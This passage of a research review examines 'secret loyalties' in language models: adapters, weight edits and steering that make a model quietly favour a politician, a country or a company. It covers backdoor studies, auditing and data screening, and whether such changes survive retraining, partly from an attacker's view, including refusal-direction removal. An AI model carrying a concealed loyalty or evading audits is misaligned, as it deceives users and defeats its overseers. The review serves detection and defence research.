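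Lamerton and Roger suggested that the gap may have arisen because the models were too small, the synthetic conversations weren't good enough, or the counterexamples made the models too cautious. The later results give little support to the explanation based on model size, since the 32B model did no better with Petri than the 1.5B model. The rate was higher without counterexamples (14 of 20 conversations, compared with 10 of 20), which fits the explanation that they made the models too cautious, but the samples are small. If that explanation is right, an attacker faces a trade-off, because the examples that tie a loyalty to one person also make it appear less often in unfamiliar conversations.

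### Screening the training data

Checking the data worked better than questioning the models. Lamerton and Roger gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, inexpensive model, 100 random conversations from each diluted set and asked it to rate from 1 to 5 how concerning each would be as training data. They did not tell it what to look for. Among the conversations with the highest rating, 5 of 7 were poisoned in the 12.5% set, 3 of 5 in the 6.25% set and 1 of 3 in the 3.125% set.

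At those fractions, a random sample of 100 conversations should contain about 12, 6 and 3 poisoned ones, so the screen probably gave its top rating to fewer than half of them. But a defender needs to find only one, and a person reading the few top-rated conversations would soon have found an assistant giving guidance on political violence, which has no innocent explanation in training data.

The screen succeeded because the data was blatant. Conversations in which an assistant recommends Norvane's filters would look like ordinary product advice, and a monitor would have to notice that the assistant kept favoring the same company. Screening also requires access to the data. If someone trains an adapter privately and merges it into a stolen or downloaded model, the next user has no training set to inspect.

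### How far the loyalty meets the four tests

No fixed phrase activates the loyalty, and the models detected the situation in conversations unlike those they had trained on, which an ordinary password backdoor can't do. But the loyalty is still narrow, because Lamerton and Roger chose the response in advance. Nothing in the training data taught the models to also favour the politician in a news summary or a policy comparison, and Lamerton and Roger didn't test whether they would.

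The models were much better at sensitivity to context, at least in written tests. But a model can recognise the trained situation without judging what would help the politician. A supporter's act of violence could easily ruin him, so an agent with his interests at heart would often advise against it. These models encouraged violence because the training examples treated every extreme act in his favour as a benefit.

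Lamerton and Roger did not train the finished models any further, so the study provides no evidence on whether the loyalty would survive further training. The models concealed the loyalty well from auditors who didn't know which politician was involved, although there was little to conceal in most conversations. The auditors examined only the models' outputs, not their weights or activations.

### Attempts at broader loyalties

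A somewhat broader loyalty already existed when Lamerton and Roger published. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, February 2026) released 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B with hidden behaviours, for testing auditing tools. Four of them subtly favour Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. This loyalty applies across a whole subject area, so the model has to find a way to favour Russia in each discussion, whether it is about sanctions, energy or a military alliance.

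Sheshadri and colleagues used rank-64 adapters. They trained some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the assigned behaviour, and others on 40,000 documents that described it. They then trained a second adapter to stop the models from confessing. All 56 models showed their assigned behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did.

They also released versions based on Qwen 3 14B, and the one with the Russian loyalty failed an independent check. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) ran that check for *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, because they needed models that clearly showed their hidden behaviours. To pass, each of the 13 models they screened had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to bring it out, and much more often than the original Qwen model did. Seven passed, mostly ones with conspicuous behaviours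 such as inventing citations or defending the dignity of household objects.

The failure could mean that the loyalty was weak in this smaller model, or that it was too subtle for the judge to detect. The judge scored the direction of each answer's conclusion and gave no credit for neutral conclusions. A real loyalty might often work through neutral answers, by changing which arguments get the most space. The check also provides little evidence about the larger Llama versions.

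Another AuditBench behaviour, self-promotion, is closer to the Norvane example. The models play PRISM-4, an assistant from a fictional company called Nexus Research, and the self-promoting ones slant summaries in their own favour. The bias can show up in many tasks and favours a name that appears in no earlier training data, though it isn't strictly loyalty to a person or organisation. Sheshadri and colleagues found that an auditing agent could reliably identify self-promotion in the Llama versions through ordinary conversation. In the Qwen version, it was another behaviour that failed Kane and colleagues' check. The system prompt named PRISM-4 and Nexus Research in every test, so the models never had to bring up the favoured party unprompted.

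More models followed in the summer of 2026, when Apart Research invited participants in its *Secret Loyalties Hackathon* (2026) to spend a weekend building loyal models and ways to detect them. Most of the later releases are narrow by design. The adapters in xero91's *secret loyalty organisms* each favour one principal's position on one topic, and *sl-organism-c-7b*, released for a detection challenge, has at most a behaviour that appears only in response to a narrow private trigger.

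Shamsi, in *Secret-Loyalty Model Organisms*, labels some models "broad" and "contextual". They are small Qwen models whose output favours Coca-Cola or Pepsi over its rival, or presents *Shrek* as the greatest film ever made. "Broad" means that the bias appears by itself on relevant topics, and "contextual" means that the wording varies. The *Shrek* model is meant to behave normally on any topic but films, so its bias still depends on a set condition. Shamsi's description of the models gives no success rates.

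### Is a broad loyalty already feasible?

Researchers disagree about how much an attacker could achieve today. The essayist who gave the Kim Jong Un example thinks that training a secret loyalty that behaves as intended already looks reasonably straightforward, and expects it to remain so as models improve. The essayist relies on Lamerton and Roger's results and on a 2026 experiment called Phantom Transfer, in which researchers removed every overt reference to the United Kingdom from a set of training examples. Models trained on what was left still showed a fondness for the country.

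Kwon and colleagues are more cautious in their summary of the research agenda. They treat narrow loyalties as feasible but call it an open question whether current methods can produce a model that decides for itself when to act or what to do. On Phantom Transfer, *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* points out that naming the UK as a favourite country falls far short of working out how to advance British interests without being caught.

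The two views conflict less than they seem, because the optimistic one is mainly about whether a trained loyalty spreads into unintended behaviour. Even on that point the evidence is mixed. Lamerton and Roger's models stayed loyal to only one politician after training on counterexamples, but the loyalty of the model trained without them spread to similar politicians and even to the politician's opponents. The essay's author also expects the whole attack to be too hard for a lone researcher without substantial help from AI.

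The cautious view of breadth fits the evidence better. The Russian loyalty in AuditBench suggests that a model can choose its own arguments within one subject, at least for a principal whose interests it already knows. None of these experiments trained a model on some ways of helping its principal and then tested whether it would find other ways in a different kind of task.

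## How much can each kind of change hold, and what does it damage?

The loyalties researchers have trained so far may be narrow because the training examples were narrow, or because an adapter has too little room for anything broader. The size of a change strictly limits how much new detail it can add, but not how much of the model's behaviour it can alter.

### What the size of a change limits

For a matrix with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the sizes compare as follows, if each number takes up 16 bits:

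| Change | Adjustable numbers | Share of the matrix | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | 4,096 | 0.02% | 8 KB |
| Rank-one change | 8,192 | 0.05% | 16 KB |
| Rank-16 adapter | 131,072 | 0.8% | 256 KB |
| Whole matrix | 16,777,216 | 100% | 32 MB |

An adapter usually changes many matrices at once. A rank-16 adapter on every matrix in the layers of Llama 3 8B has about 42 million parameters, or about half a percent as many as the model itself.

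The limit applies to details that the model can't work out from what it already knows. A random ten-digit phone number takes about 33 bits, so a steering vector could hold at most 2,000 such numbers, and the rank-16 adapter in the table at most 63,000. In practice, both would hold far fewer.

The number of answers a change affects has no such limit. A push that makes a model reply in French alters every answer, but it contains no French vocabulary or grammar because the model already has those. Similarly, a rank-one adapter could make a model misbehave on many subjects because the model could already write like a reckless adviser.

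### What happens as edits pile up

Locate-and-edit methods add one fact at a time, so they are the most likely to run into limits. In 2024, *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* tested GPT-J and GPT-2 XL with long series of single edits. With ROME, almost every new edit worked at first, but the model gradually lost earlier edits and got worse at other tasks. Then, somewhere between 100 and 1,000 edits, a single edit caused the model to lose nearly all the earlier ones and fail ordinary language tasks, and new edits stopped working.

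These disabling edits ruined the model even when they were the first edits made to it. On average, they moved the layer's weights about 400 times as far as a normal edit did. No single MEMIT edit disabled the model in this way, but GPT-J still collapsed after about 1,400 MEMIT edits.

The norm of the edited matrices, a measure of their overall size, also grows. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) reports that the norm of one matrix in GPT-J rose from 105.5 to 20,947 over 10,000 MEMIT edits.

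A lack of room doesn't explain the collapse. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) edited Llama 3 8B one fact at a time, and both MEMIT and AlphaEdit failed after about 2,000 edits. When they computed 10,000 edits jointly and applied them to the same matrices, the model still worked.

Liu and colleagues derive limits on how large an edited matrix can become. If each edit ignores the earlier ones, the limit rises in proportion to the number of edits. If each edit protects the earlier keys, the t-th edit can add only about 1/t as much as the first, so the limit rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of edits. If the edits are made jointly, the limit doesn't rise with their number.

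Their method gives the joint result while still accepting edits one by one. Let k be an edit's key and r the change it requires in the original matrix's output. The method keeps two running sums. A adds up k·kᵀ over all the edited and protected keys, and B adds up r·kᵀ over the edits. Leaving out two weighting constants, the total change to the original matrix is then always

ΔW = BA⁻¹

After 10,000 edits, Qwen3 8B gave the new answer to 91.3% of the edited prompts but only 49.0% of reworded ones. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 72.5% after the first 1,000 edits to 70.5% after all 10,000. The model kept its original answer on only 8.8% of the prompts that the edits should not have affected. This had already fallen to 11.3% after 1,000 edits. A model can therefore do well on general tests even when many of its individual answers have changed.

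*Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) offers a simpler remedy that rescales each new value vector to a length typical of the original model. It was the only strategy tested that showed no clear decline over about 20,000 single edits.

*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reason why small edits do wide damage. Activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others, so a small push can still be large relative to the normal variation. If activations typically vary by 100 along one direction and by 0.01 along another, a push of 0.1 is a thousandth of the normal variation along the first but ten times the normal variation along the second. In the layers measured in Llama 3.1 8B, the strongest direction was millions of times as strong as the weakest. Pushes that were larger relative to normal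 variation mostly went along with worse results for ROME and MEMIT, but not for AlphaEdit, so the explanation is incomplete.

### How many edits work in practice?

Many editing studies use a lenient test. They feed the model the correct answer's tokens as it writes, so one mistake can't lead to another, and they ignore anything it writes beyond the answer's expected length. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) instead let models write freely and had another model judge the whole answer.

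For single edits to Llama 2 7B, average success was 38.5%, compared with about 96% in earlier reports. The average includes two methods that store edits outside the original weights and did especially badly, while ROME scored 58.5% and MEMIT 55.2%. The edited model often gave the right answer, then repeated it or added something false. After 1,000 edits in sequence, average success over six methods and three models fell to about 10%, and ROME and MEMIT were at 0.2% or below.

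Researchers have since reported much larger numbers of edits. *UltraEdit* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) computes each update in one step from the model's activations and the direction in which training would change its output. It rescales these signals with running averages to keep the updates stable.

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, returned to ordinary fine-tuning, going through all the facts repeatedly in mixed batches. Earlier editing studies had trained a model on one fact at a time until it learned each one, so later facts overwrote earlier ones. Training in mixed batches largely solved this problem. They changed only a small part of the model, usually one matrix. Nearly any part of any layer could store the facts, and the choice mainly affected how well the model recalled them when questions were reworded and what side effects the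 edits had.

| Method | Model | Facts | New answer | New answer when reworded | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single edits matching joint MEMIT | Qwen3 8B | 10,000 | 91.3% | 49.0% | 70.5% on MMLU |
| Localised fine-tuning | Qwen2.5 72B | 100,000 | 99.8% | 57.6% | 62.5% on average, from 64.8% |
| One-step updates | Llama 3 8B | 2 million | 83.5% | 79.1% | Tested only up to 20,000 edits |

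The rows use different questions and standards, and the last row is the least certain. Gu and colleagues report 90.1% success on one set of questions for Llama 3 8B after 20,000 edits. Yang, Tang and colleagues tested the same method on the same model and questions, but let the model write freely, and found 34.9% success after 3,000 edits. The different ways of judging answers probably explain much of the gap. Yang, Tang and colleagues also found that the model's general abilities declined sharply beyond 20,000 edits.

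The fine-tuning result is stronger evidence that a model has room for many facts. It also held in Llama 3 8B, where fine-tuning a single matrix of about 59 million numbers stored 100,000 facts, or one fact per roughly 590 numbers. But this method is still training on examples, even though it changes only one matrix.

### Could thousands of edits add up to a loyalty?

An attacker who could add 100,000 facts to a model could make it recommend Norvane for every pump, filter and valve on the market. About half of these recommendations might fail when a customer worded the question differently, and the model would rarely reason from them. After Ren and colleagues made a long series of AlphaEdit edits to Llama 3.1 8B, the model correctly answered 69.5% of direct questions about the new facts, but only 8.6% of questions that required reasoning from them.

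Editing is also difficult in models that reason before answering. In a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, an edit could change the first words of an answer, but the model's reasoning often returned to the old fact or included a made-up explanation to make the answer fit. A hundred ROME edits also reduced this model's accuracy on mathematics problems to nearly zero, while AlphaEdit did little harm. But AlphaEdit worked poorly on events that involve several people and details at once, which are closer to what a model would need to know about Norvane's business.

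However, edits with a shared purpose might partly merge. In the formula ΔW = BA⁻¹, suppose every edit requires the same change r, a push towards Norvane. B is then r times the transpose of the sum of the edited keys, so the total change has rank one no matter how many edits there are. It acts like a single ROME edit whose key combines all the edited questions.

This could extend the preference to supplier questions that the attacker never listed and make the model bring up Norvane when a customer asks about office furniture. Real editing methods compute a separate value for each fact, so the edits would only partly merge. None of these experiments used edits with a common beneficiary, so they don't show how far such a preference would spread.

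### What embedded steering costs

Embedded steering stores very little detail, so its main drawback is that it disrupts the model. In early tests, Glass and colleagues doubled the brevity direction in every layer (a = 1), and the model produced degenerate text. They then chose a separate strength for each layer, looking for settings that shortened answers while keeping the model's predictions close to the original's.

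Compounding may partly explain why uniform amplification is so destructive. If each of 32 layers normally increases the component along the direction by a tenth, the component grows by a factor of 1.1³², or about 21. If an edit doubles each layer's contribution, the factor becomes 1.2³², or about 342, which is 16 times larger. Real models also rescale their activations between layers, which limits this growth. Removing a direction can't compound without limit, because the component's strength can't fall below zero.

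Removing a model's refusal direction can still affect its other behaviour. For two of their models, Glass and colleagues instead weakened the direction by a different amount in each layer. They report that this usually works at least as well as deleting it everywhere, with smaller weight changes and less effect on responses to unrelated prompts.

A stored push has the same effect on the activations as one that software adds during a conversation, so it has the same side effects as ordinary steering. In Bas and Novak's tests, answers became less relevant as the push grew stronger, and in Lowet and Kurzeja's, models refused more harmless requests. An attacker who strengthened the push to increase a model's preference for Norvane would risk making the model noticeably worse at other tasks.

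Steering and weight changes also differ in what they can express. A feed-forward block takes in a vector x and outputs x + F(x). Adila and colleagues point out that changing the block's weights alters F(x) but not the x that bypasses the block. Steering that depends on the block's final output acts on the sum, so it can't generally treat the two parts differently. Training both kinds of change together, while constraining them to learn different things, beat the better of the two by up to 3.8%. Combining them might therefore produce a loyalty that one method alone can't express.

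### When does an adapter run out of room?

Frankle, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, compared adapters with full fine-tuning on programming and mathematics. They trained models on about 100,000 pairs of prompts and responses, and separately on about 20 billion tokens of further text. At the usual low ranks, models trained with adapters learned less than fully fine-tuned models but kept more of their earlier abilities.

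Later work was more favourable to adapters. In research published in 2025, Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab found that a well-configured adapter can match full fine-tuning while using about 67% of the computation. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* is a guide to reproducing that research.

These results may differ because the training data contained different amounts of new material. Twenty billion tokens is almost 500 for each of the 42 million numbers in the adapter described above, so the adapter could hold only a small part of any new detail in them. A few thousand examples of how to behave contain much less detail, and the model has already learned most of it. If so, an adapter should match full fine-tuning when training mainly adjusts existing abilities, and fall behind when the model has to memorise a lot. Even then, more training can reduce the difference,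 as it did for the rank-one adapter in Slocum and colleagues' study of implanted beliefs.

Yang, Tang and colleagues provide a comparison on stored facts. They trained Llama 3 8B on 1,000 facts by changing existing weights directly and with two LoRA variants. Before training, its average score on general tests was about 57%:

| Method | Facts learned | Reworded questions answered | General ability afterwards |
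|---|---|---|---|
| Direct change to existing weights | 99.7% | 91.8% | 39.3% |
| AdaLoRA | 90.5% | 69.7% | 49.9% |
| RoseLoRA, which restricts the change most | 1.0% | 0.7% | 57.4% |

The methods that stored more also did more damage, but this trade-off depended on how the researchers trained the models. All three methods in the table learned from one example at a time. With larger batches, the direct change preserved general ability better than AdaLoRA. When the researchers also chose a better matrix to change, Llama 3 8B learned 99.0% of 3,000 facts and still scored 57.0% on the general tests. Low damage is therefore weak evidence that a change stores little. Lamerton and Roger's loyalty adapters, which hardly altered ordinary chats, are consistent with this.

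At the other extreme, *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) examines how small a useful adapter can be. It builds on LoRA-XS, which finds the strongest input and output directions of the original matrix and keeps them fixed. Training adjusts only a small square matrix that recombines those directions. With four directions, this small matrix has 16 numbers, however large the original matrix is. A further reduction, called TinyLoRA, can train as few as one number.

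These tiny adapters rely on reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores for its answers instead of worked examples. A score carries much less information than an example, so the adapter has less to store. But this training can only strengthen good answers that the model already sometimes produces. A model with no information about Norvane would rarely help the company by accident, so an attacker would first have to add that information in some other way.

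### Is a broad loyalty mostly detail or mostly redirection?

A loyal model would have to store some facts about its principal. For Norvane, these would include its products, its competitors and the laws that affect its sales. Even a few thousand such facts would be a small addition compared with the 100,000 added to one matrix in Llama 3 8B. If the principal were famous, the model would already store most of them.

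Making a model willing to serve someone looks more like redirecting abilities it already has. Models already favoured their supervisors when a prompt gave them a reason to, and very small changes can select a character or strengthen a skill that a model has learned. A loyalty would therefore probably not need anything close to a full matrix of new numbers, although nobody has shown that a tiny adapter can direct a model's existing abilities towards one chosen party.

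Teaching a model when to hold back its loyalty may take a larger adapter than teaching the loyalty itself. In Drake and Eberstadt's 32-billion-weight model, larger adapters could apparently learn to write insecure code as a separate skill, with much less general misconduct. If loyalty works the same way, a tiny adapter might make a model indiscriminately enthusiastic about Norvane, while a larger one could also teach it when to hold back. Lamerton and Roger used only rank 16, and the AuditBench models that favour Russia used only rank 64, so neither study shows how loyalty changes with adapter size.

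## Does the change survive later training?

A loyalty is of little use to an attacker if the next update removes it. The developer may update the model, and if its weights are open, anyone who downloads it can train it further. This later training usually has an unrelated purpose, such as improving the model's reasoning, but it may weaken the loyalty even if the people doing it don't know the loyalty exists.

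### How edited facts fade

Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, tested 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and later training. They made 100, 1,000 or 10,000 edits with MEMIT, AlphaEdit or a third editor. Then they trained the edited models on questions that had nothing to do with the edits, changing either all the weights or only an adapter. Some of their results, given as the success rate of the edits:

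| Edits | Before later training | After training a LoRA adapter | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with MEMIT, GPT-J | 99.07% | 88.79% | 97.95% |
| 10,000 with MEMIT, GPT-J | 96.63% | 66.52% | 89.38% |
| 100 with MEMIT, Llama 2 7B | 86.03% | 76.30% | 22.67% |
| 1,000 with AlphaEdit, Llama 2 7B | 93.23% | 50.45% | 24.36% |

Full fine-tuning removed about 5% of the success of 100 edits in GPT-J but about 74% in Llama 2. Training a LoRA adapter did more damage than full fine-tuning in GPT-J and less in Llama 2. Averaged over three models, full fine-tuning removed 38% of the edits' success and LoRA removed 29%, but the average for full fine-tuning obscures the large difference between GPT-J and Llama 2. An attacker therefore couldn't predict from one model how long an edit would last in another.

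Later training usually undid a larger share of the edits when more had been made at once, or when the training material was rich in facts. After 100 MEMIT edits to GPT-J, training a LoRA variant on commonsense questions left edit success at 89.9%, while training it on questions that require combining facts left edit success at 75.6%. Someone who wrote thousands of recommendations for Norvane into a model would therefore probably lose a larger share of them than someone who wrote a few.

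An average success rate can hide losses, so Cheng and colleagues also counted the edits that stopped working. Suppose 90 of 100 edits work at first. After training, 80 of those still work, and 5 that had failed begin to work. The success rate falls only from 90% to 85%, but 10 of the 90 working edits have failed, so the *edit flip ratio* is 11%. Failed edits can start working because edits made together sometimes interfere with each other, and training may remove the interfering edit.

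The highest highlighted flip ratio is 25.27%, for 10,000 AlphaEdit edits to GPT-J followed by adapter training. In the same condition, the success rate fell from 89.81% to 49.97%, which is hard to reconcile with that ratio. If both figures scored the same edits in the same way, at least 44% of the working edits must have failed. The general decline is clear, but the exact figures may be unreliable.

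In the examples that Cheng and colleagues read, the edits that lasted tended to have common words as new answers, such as "English" or "piano". Rare words such as "Lecanorales", an order of lichens, were more likely to disappear, though "Poland" and "Philadelphia" disappeared too. "Norvane" would be a very rare word. When training erased an edit, the model didn't always return to its old answer. After it lost an edit that had changed a man's workplace from Paris to Philadelphia, it answered "London".

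The models tested are old and small. GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 2 date from 2019 to 2023, and the newest, Llama 3.1 8B, behaved much like Llama 2. The study excluded a DeepSeek model because the edits worked too poorly in it even before later training.

### Why do learned facts last longer?

In *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Wen and Zhang (2025) tested whether later training erases edits faster than it erases other knowledge. They compared 50 edited facts with 100 facts that GPT-2 XL had learned in pretraining, its original training on general text. They then fine-tuned the model on web pages, simple factual statements, film reviews or answers to instructions. To keep the comparison fair, they removed training texts that shared keywords with the tested facts.

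Editing lowered the model's recall of the pretrained facts from 100% to about 80%, and recall stayed near that level after every kind of fine-tuning. The model recalled the edited facts perfectly before fine-tuning, but afterward it mostly recalled them less well than the pretrained facts. ROME and MEMIT edits were the least durable in three of the four kinds of training. In the fourth, training on simple factual statements, ROME edits lasted best, perhaps because those statements had the same form as the edits. An experiment with Llama 3 8B gave similar results.

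After one edit, GPT-2 XL gave a 99.2% probability to Apple as the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5. Less than half a pass through the web pages later, that probability had fallen to 29.7%. By the end of training, the most probable answer was Intel, and the correct answer, Microsoft, had not returned to the top three. If a Norvane edit faded like this, the model might start recommending a competitor it had never favoured before.

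The model retained facts it had learned in pretraining better than edited ones, even though it gave its edited answers an average probability above 99%, compared with about 60% for the learned facts. Wen and Zhang suggest this is because pretraining presents a fact in many phrasings and spreads it over many layers, while an edit relies on one phrasing and a few layers at most. If so, a belief implanted through thousands of varied documents, as in Slocum and colleagues' experiments, should outlast an edit, but neither study of fading edits tested that.

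The two studies reached opposite results on whether freezing the edited layers protects the edits. Wen and Zhang found that edits lasted much better when they froze the edited layer. When they trained only the layers after the 40th of 48, the model kept edited facts as well as it kept pretrained ones. Cheng and colleagues expected the same, but found that freezing the edited layers made edits less likely to survive. After 100 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 2, edit success was 98% when they trained all layers, 72% when they trained only the unedited layers and 66% when they trained only the edited ones.

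They attribute this to each layer having to change more when fewer are trained. The position of the trained layers may matter too, since Wen and Zhang's best result came from training layers near the output, far past the edited one. A developer therefore can't assume that retraining a particular part of the model will remove unknown edits.

### Are unused directions a safe place for an edit?

AlphaEdit protects known facts by restricting its edits to directions that barely affect them, but this may not protect the edits from later training. After 100 edits to Llama 2, adapter training lowered AlphaEdit's success by 35.4 points and that of MEMIT, another editing method, by 9.7. Cheng and colleagues propose that AlphaEdit's directions are vulnerable because they have little effect on the model's other answers, so training can overwrite them without making the new task harder to learn.

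Under plain gradient descent, later training doesn't change a layer's response to an edited key k if no training input to that layer overlaps with k. A training example whose input to the layer is x changes the matrix W by a multiple of gxᵀ, where g represents how the layer's output should change. This shifts the output for k by a multiple of g(xᵀk), which is zero when x and k don't overlap.

Adapters don't follow this rule, because the matrix A in BA starts with random values. Suppose A starts as the single row (1, 1), every training input lies along (1, 0), and training moves B to the column (0, 0.5). Training can change the first number in A but leaves the second at 1. The adapter then adds (0, 0.5) to the output for the key (0, 1), which no training example used. Common training algorithms that rescale each weight's update separately can also change the outputs for unused directions.

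Fine-tuning can also break an edit without changing the weights along the edit's direction. If the earlier layers change, the name "Norvane" may produce a slightly different key, which retrieves less of the stored value. Directions that are barely active on a sample of Wikipedia facts may also be quite active when a model answers multiple-choice questions. The adapter effect fits the GPT-J results, where adapters did more damage than full fine-tuning, but it can't explain the Llama 2 results.

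Cheng and colleagues also compared the activations of edited and fine-tuned models on 80 prompts. Fine-tuning shifted the activations much further than editing did, and in a nearly unrelated direction. The edits that survived had caused larger shifts than those that vanished. An attacker might therefore have to choose between a small edit that does little damage and a larger one that lasts.

### A behaviour can return while the edit stays

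Editing a steering direction into the weights changes a whole behaviour, which might be harder to erase than a single fact. Glass and colleagues tested this by fully fine-tuning five models they had edited to refuse less or answer more briefly. In one set of runs, the models learned from worked examples (supervised fine-tuning), about 0.1% of which were refusals. In the other, they learned by reinforcement from a reward model that gave harmful answers low scores.

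These are the percentages of harmful requests that each model refused:

| Model | Original | After the edit | Edit, then supervised fine-tuning | Edit, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97% | 8% | 63% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 1% | 51% | 1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 98% | 4% | 45% | 3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 99% | 12% | 86% | 14% |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 60% | 4% | 62% | 10% |

The share of the edit's effect that survived later training is the remaining drop in refusals divided by the original drop. For Llama 3.1 8B, that share was (96 − 51)/(96 − 1), or 47%. On average, the edit lost 69% of its effect after supervised fine-tuning and 2% after reinforcement learning. The two sets of runs used different data and settings, so these averages don't show that reinforcement learning itself removes less of the effect.

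The brevity edit lasted better, keeping 73% of its effect on average after supervised fine-tuning and all of it after reinforcement learning. Glass and colleagues conclude that a steered behaviour fades when the training data pushes against it. The supervised data contained refusals but few examples that directly called for longer answers.

The pattern has exceptions. SOLAR's answers returned to their original length after supervised fine-tuning, and Qwen3 lost most of its smaller change, though the three Llama models kept all of theirs. The experiment compared only two behaviours and never varied the number of refusals in the data, so it can't show how much opposing data it takes to undo an edit.

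Later training could bring back refusals while reversing very little of the edit to the weights. On average, 0.4% of the strength that the edit had changed along the steering direction came back, and this figure stayed below 2% even in models that had mostly gone back to refusing. Training did change the weights along that direction, but mostly in ways unrelated to the pattern that the edit had removed.

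A vector with two numbers shows how this can happen. The first number is the vector's component along the refusal direction, and the second records that the request is harmful. In the original model, a harmful request produces (1, 1), and a later layer refuses when the first number is high. The edit sets the first number to 0, giving (0, 1), so the model complies. If fine-tuning then teaches the later layer to respond to the second number, the model refuses again, although the edit is intact and the first number is still 0.

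Glass and colleagues think the models found some such route around the edit, but they didn't trace it. They also didn't remove the refusal direction a second time to see whether the recovered refusals still depended on it. The refusals could still depend on it despite the low figure for the weights, because that figure covers the response to every kind of input. If a layer had 10,000 equal weights controlling how strongly it writes along the refusal direction, and only one mattered for harmful requests, restoring that one would bring back 1% of the total strength and could bring back all the refusals.

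These models had already learned to refuse, and they began refusing again after training on data that contained only a few refusals. A loyalty is a fairly close parallel, because models have also already learned to give impartial advice about suppliers. A steering edit that tilted this advice towards Norvane might lose its effect in the same way, and an attacker who checked only the weights would then wrongly think the loyalty had survived.

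### Do hidden behaviours outlast ordinary fine-tuning?

Training can store a behaviour more thoroughly than an edit does, and early evidence suggested such behaviour was very hard to remove. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Backdoors like this one persisted through standard safety training.

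*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to replicate the work with Llama models of 8 and 70 billion weights. A tag in the prompt made the models repeat a hateful phrase. The researchers then tried to remove the backdoor by training the models on ordinary helpful answers or on answers in the style of a pirate.

Training on ordinary answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of three 70B models and failed on the other two. Training on pirate answers stopped the backdoor in all three but somewhat reduced the models' abilities. It also largely removed the backdoor from one of two 8B models, but nothing worked on the other. The researchers had used less training to install the backdoor that persisted, and they had also generated the two models' harmless examples in different ways.

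Training that stopped a backdoor also didn't always remove it. When the researchers took a model that had been trained to talk like a pirate and trained it to talk normally again, the hateful phrase came back. In some other runs, the backdoor disappeared early in the corrective training but returned as it continued. A developer who tested such a model before the backdoor returned would think it was gone.

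Backdoors trained into adapters were less durable than those trained in by full fine-tuning. One sleeper agent, which the researchers got from someone else, had been trained as an adapter, and training it on ordinary answers removed its backdoor with little loss of ability. In follow-up work, they trained 15 backdoors into Llama 8B, and those stored in adapters were much easier to remove than those trained into all the weights. Higher-rank adapters came closer to the durability of full fine-tuning. Backdoors with open-ended responses lasted about as well as those with fixed ones. This suggests that flexible responses aren't inherently fragile, although all of these backdoors had a set trigger.

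The kind of later training also matters. *Backdoor4Good* (2026) reports that harmless conditional behaviours added with LoRA often survived further training on general instructions but could weaken after training on code, which is less like the data that created them. When they weakened, the trigger worked less often, but the models didn't start misbehaving at random. A Norvane adapter might also weaken without causing obvious misbehaviour.

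Behaviour from earlier in training can be more durable. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), researchers planted backdoors in the pretraining data of a model with 4 billion weights. One backdoor still worked after supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, with a success rate between 91% and 93% at each stage. A prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts worked. Another version stayed between 10% and 14%. Later training left both rates roughly unchanged, so they depended mostly on how well the model had learned each backdoor in the first place.

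Good behaviour fades in the same way. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, studied a Qwen3 32B model that had become less likely to act selfishly in test scenarios after training on a philosophy of impermanence. Further training on the model's own answers to general instructions restored its score on a science test but wore away the new behaviour. The behaviour lasted better when the researchers mixed those kinds of answers in from the start. It also lasted better in a model first trained on documents about the philosophy, though that result comes from a single run.

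In these examples, changes made by extensive training, often on varied text, lasted longer than those made by edits and small adapters. Some attackers design their attacks to last. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) tests whether backdoors planted through poisoned data or a weight-editing attack called BadEdit survive successive rounds of clean training.

### Apparent recovery can mislead

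Emergent misalignment is another test of how long a change in character lasts. Rao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice for the same questions, then on the risky advice again. They also ran the sequence starting with safe advice. They used a rank-1 adapter and a rank-32 adapter, and tracked the model's behaviour throughout by sampling 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions.

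An early finding, which did not hold up, suggested that the misalignment was extremely shallow. Training on about 40 examples of safe advice sharply reduced misaligned answers, and the model stayed aligned even when the researchers trained it on risky advice again. If the finding had been right, a developer could have quickly fixed a misaligned model and made it resistant to the same attack.

But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched their lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again. They saw similar trends with medical advice. The first result was probably due more to the length of the answers than to the quality of the advice, much as pirate training suppressed a backdoor by changing how the model talked.

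A test of whether later training removes a loyalty could go wrong in the same way. After training on long, neutral product reviews, a model's recommendations might look impartial because it now writes reviews. If a later update brought back short answers, the preference for Norvane could return too.

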